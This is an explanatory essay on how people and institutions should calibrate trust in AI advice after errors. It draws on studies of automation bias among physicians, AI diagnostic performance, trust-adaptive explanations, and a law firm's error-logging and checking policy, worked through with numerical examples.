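Suppose the lawyer and the chatbot disagree about 100 deadlines, and exactly one of them is right each time. The chatbot is right about 45 of the 50 routine deadlines and 15 of the 50 unusual ones. Always following the chatbot would give 60 right answers. Following it only on the routine deadlines would give 80, which is the best the lawyer can do.

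At first, the lawyer follows the chatbot on half of each kind. The table compares two ways of reacting to a mistake:

| | Routine deadlines on which the lawyer follows the chatbot | Unusual ones | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| After, if the lawyer trusts it less on everything | 15 | 15 | 46 | 16 | 18 |
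| After, if the lawyer becomes more selective | 40 | 10 | 68 | 0 | 12 |

The selective lawyer's reaction is better by 22 right answers, but a researcher who measured only the reliance level would conclude that the lawyer had not reacted to the mistake, since the total is still 50. To judge a reaction, researchers need to know which advice the person stopped following as well as how much.

In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had to use the model for all of their forecasts or none of them. They couldn't become more selective, so the experiments don't show whether people could have learned to use the model better after seeing it err.

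Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues fitted their ideal decision-maker's choices to the experiment's own results, which gave it an unfair advantage, but they report that a less generous standard led to the same conclusions.

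In another experiment, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from considering the person's own guess. After a mistake, someone using such an AI should still follow it nearly every time, unless the mistake shows them what kind of review it gets wrong.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Wrong medical advice can do far more harm than a missed deadline, yet doctors often follow it when it comes from a machine. Researchers call this automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

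*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six.

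Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's was right 76.1% of the time. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors, so the drop in those three was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

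Some doctors who repeat an AI's mistake would have made it without the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations that 13 family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation, but doctors saw them only in some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw it and 38.8% of the time if they did not. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the AI caused only about a third of the errors it shared with doctors who saw its suggestion. Overall, the AI helped, since the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes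 the AI.

Sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

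The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for the AI's. Still, physicians thought a source supported the wrong answer in almost half of these cases, so checking the sources had a d of only about 0.5.

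Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but it still often misleads even very experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

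Seeing the AI's reasoning does not seem to help doctors much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a misleading response from a language model, and showing them its reasoning did not reduce this effect.

Doctors who follow a wrong diagnosis usually have not noticed that it is wrong. This is a reason to decide how much to check advice based on what is at stake, rather than waiting for a visible mistake.

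### What doctors lose by ignoring an AI

Ignoring an AI can also cause harm. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October, of a system that coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

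An AI that is right 83% of the time still gets 17 cases in 100 wrong, but a physician who saw one of those mistakes and went back to working alone would, on these figures, get 64 in 100 wrong. It is better to keep using the AI and check its diagnoses. At that error rate, a check that catches 90% of mistakes would be worth $1,530 per diagnosis even if a wrong diagnosis cost only $10,000. The check would have to come from a specialist or a further test, because a generalist who gets most such cases wrong is unlikely to catch 90% of the AI's mistakes by thinking the case over.

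The simulation leaves out much of what matters in a hospital. Park (2026), in the Korean news article *Better Than Doctors*, reports the criticism that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and the study did not include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also did not establish what would have happened to patients. Real patients forget symptoms, and real test results arrive late. The physicians also worked without the AI, so the study measured how much better the AI's answers were than theirs, but not how well physicians would have used those answers. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

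Earlier trials suggest that doctors may use such answers poorly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may have prompted the model less skilfully than the researchers did. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

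Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. A clinic that dropped the AI after one missed tumour would probably miss more tumours. But the trial tested radiologists working with an AI, so it does not support leaving the AI to work unchecked.

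### Should an AI respond to a user's trust?

An AI could try to counteract a user's overreaction to a mistake, or their complacency after a run of right answers. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this by changing what people saw when their trust was very low or very high. Each participant worked through 30 problems, which were science questions for laypeople and diagnoses for doctors. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

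These ratings were correlated with how people treated the next piece of advice. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was below five, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above eight, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. Both changes made people's decisions more accurate and usually worked better than showing the same kind of explanation every time. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer also reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

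Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with laypeople and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was very high or very low and the person and the model had initially disagreed, decisions were right 67.8% of the time with the added explanations and 58.4% without them.

This method would be hard to use outside an experiment because it relied on people reporting their trust after every answer, and the researchers had only moderate success inferring trust from behaviour. Low trust may also be justified. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, compared with 74% for doctors working without it, so the doctors had good reason to be wary. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems could consider whether trust matches the AI's reliability, not only whether it is high or low. Otherwise, a chatbot that has just made a mistake might argue most strongly for its advice to people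 who were right to distrust it.

### When an AI catches a human expert's mistake

An AI can also check a human advisor's work. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played the role of students choosing courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid choice. The advisor then found the error by consulting a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. The final schedule was correct every time.

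Participants trusted the advisor less after an error and were less willing to use it again, even though nobody ended up with a wrong schedule. But they did not trust the AI more for catching the error. The loss of trust in the advisor was smallest with automatic warnings, though the differences between the versions could easily be due to chance. The AI was right whenever it intervened, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a false alarm.

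Lowering trust in the advisor is reasonable, because the error is evidence about the advisor's competence even if someone catches it. But someone deciding whether to use the checked advice should consider the chance that the advisor makes a mistake and the AI misses it. If the advisor is right 96% of the time and the AI catches 90% of the mistakes, only 0.4% of the final schedules will be wrong. Giving the AI no credit is harder to justify, since catching a real error is better evidence of its ability than having no errors to catch.

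### What an institution can do

A single lawyer sees too few mistakes to notice what they have in common. Suppose the 50 lawyers in a firm ask a chatbot 20 questions each about deadlines, and 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, an average of less than one per lawyer. If 25 of the 40 involve court holidays, probably nobody will notice unless the firm keeps a log of mistakes.

The log should record the type of question, the model, and how the lawyer found the mistake. It also needs to include the answers that lawyers checked and found to be right, because the firm can't estimate p from mistakes alone. Someone then has to test whether each mistake recurs by asking the same question and similar ones in new conversations, and repeat the test after every update.

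The review may show that the firm should suspend one use of the chatbot and keep the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions involve court holidays, so the chatbot gets half of those wrong and only 15 of the other 950. The table uses the same costs as before, and assumes that lawyers working alone are right 97% of the time on both kinds of question:

| The firm's response | Expected cost per question |
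|---|---|
| Carry on without checking | $400 |
| Check every date | $240 |
| Stop using the chatbot for court holidays, and follow it on the rest | $180 |
| Stop using the chatbot altogether | $600 |

The targeted suspension requires the least checking, but the firm has to find the pattern first. Until then, it should check every date. Even afterwards, it should check a random sample of the other dates, in case a new fault appears.

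*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar policy in a mathematical model of AI users and developers, in which trust means checking less often. Some users in the model check every time until they have seen safe behaviour several times in a row, then check only occasionally. If they find a violation, they go back to checking every time. A user who requires ten safe results in a row and then checks 10% of the time will make about 19 checks in the first 100 rounds if nothing goes wrong.

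In the model, AI becomes both safe and widely used only if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and the burden of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. If all users trust developers completely, developers have less reason to pay for safety. The model concerns developers who choose whether to make their systems safe, not honest mistakes, but it supports making checks less of a burden. A firm could do this by linking each citation to a database or by counting checks as paid work. Requiring checks where the stakes are high would also help when the client, not the lawyer, would bear most of the loss.

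Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since 20 hours of it did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. A firm also has to make it safe to report mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that people trusted an advisor less even when its error had been corrected, so lawyers may well prefer to fix a chatbot's mistake without logging it.

The firm also needs a test for when to end a suspension. It could ask the chatbot about court holidays in closed cases. If the chatbot still got half of them wrong, it would have only about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right in a row. But ten right answers would not rule out an error rate of 10%, and at that rate a check is still worth up to $900. The firm should therefore have lawyers check every holiday deadline for a while after it lifts the suspension.
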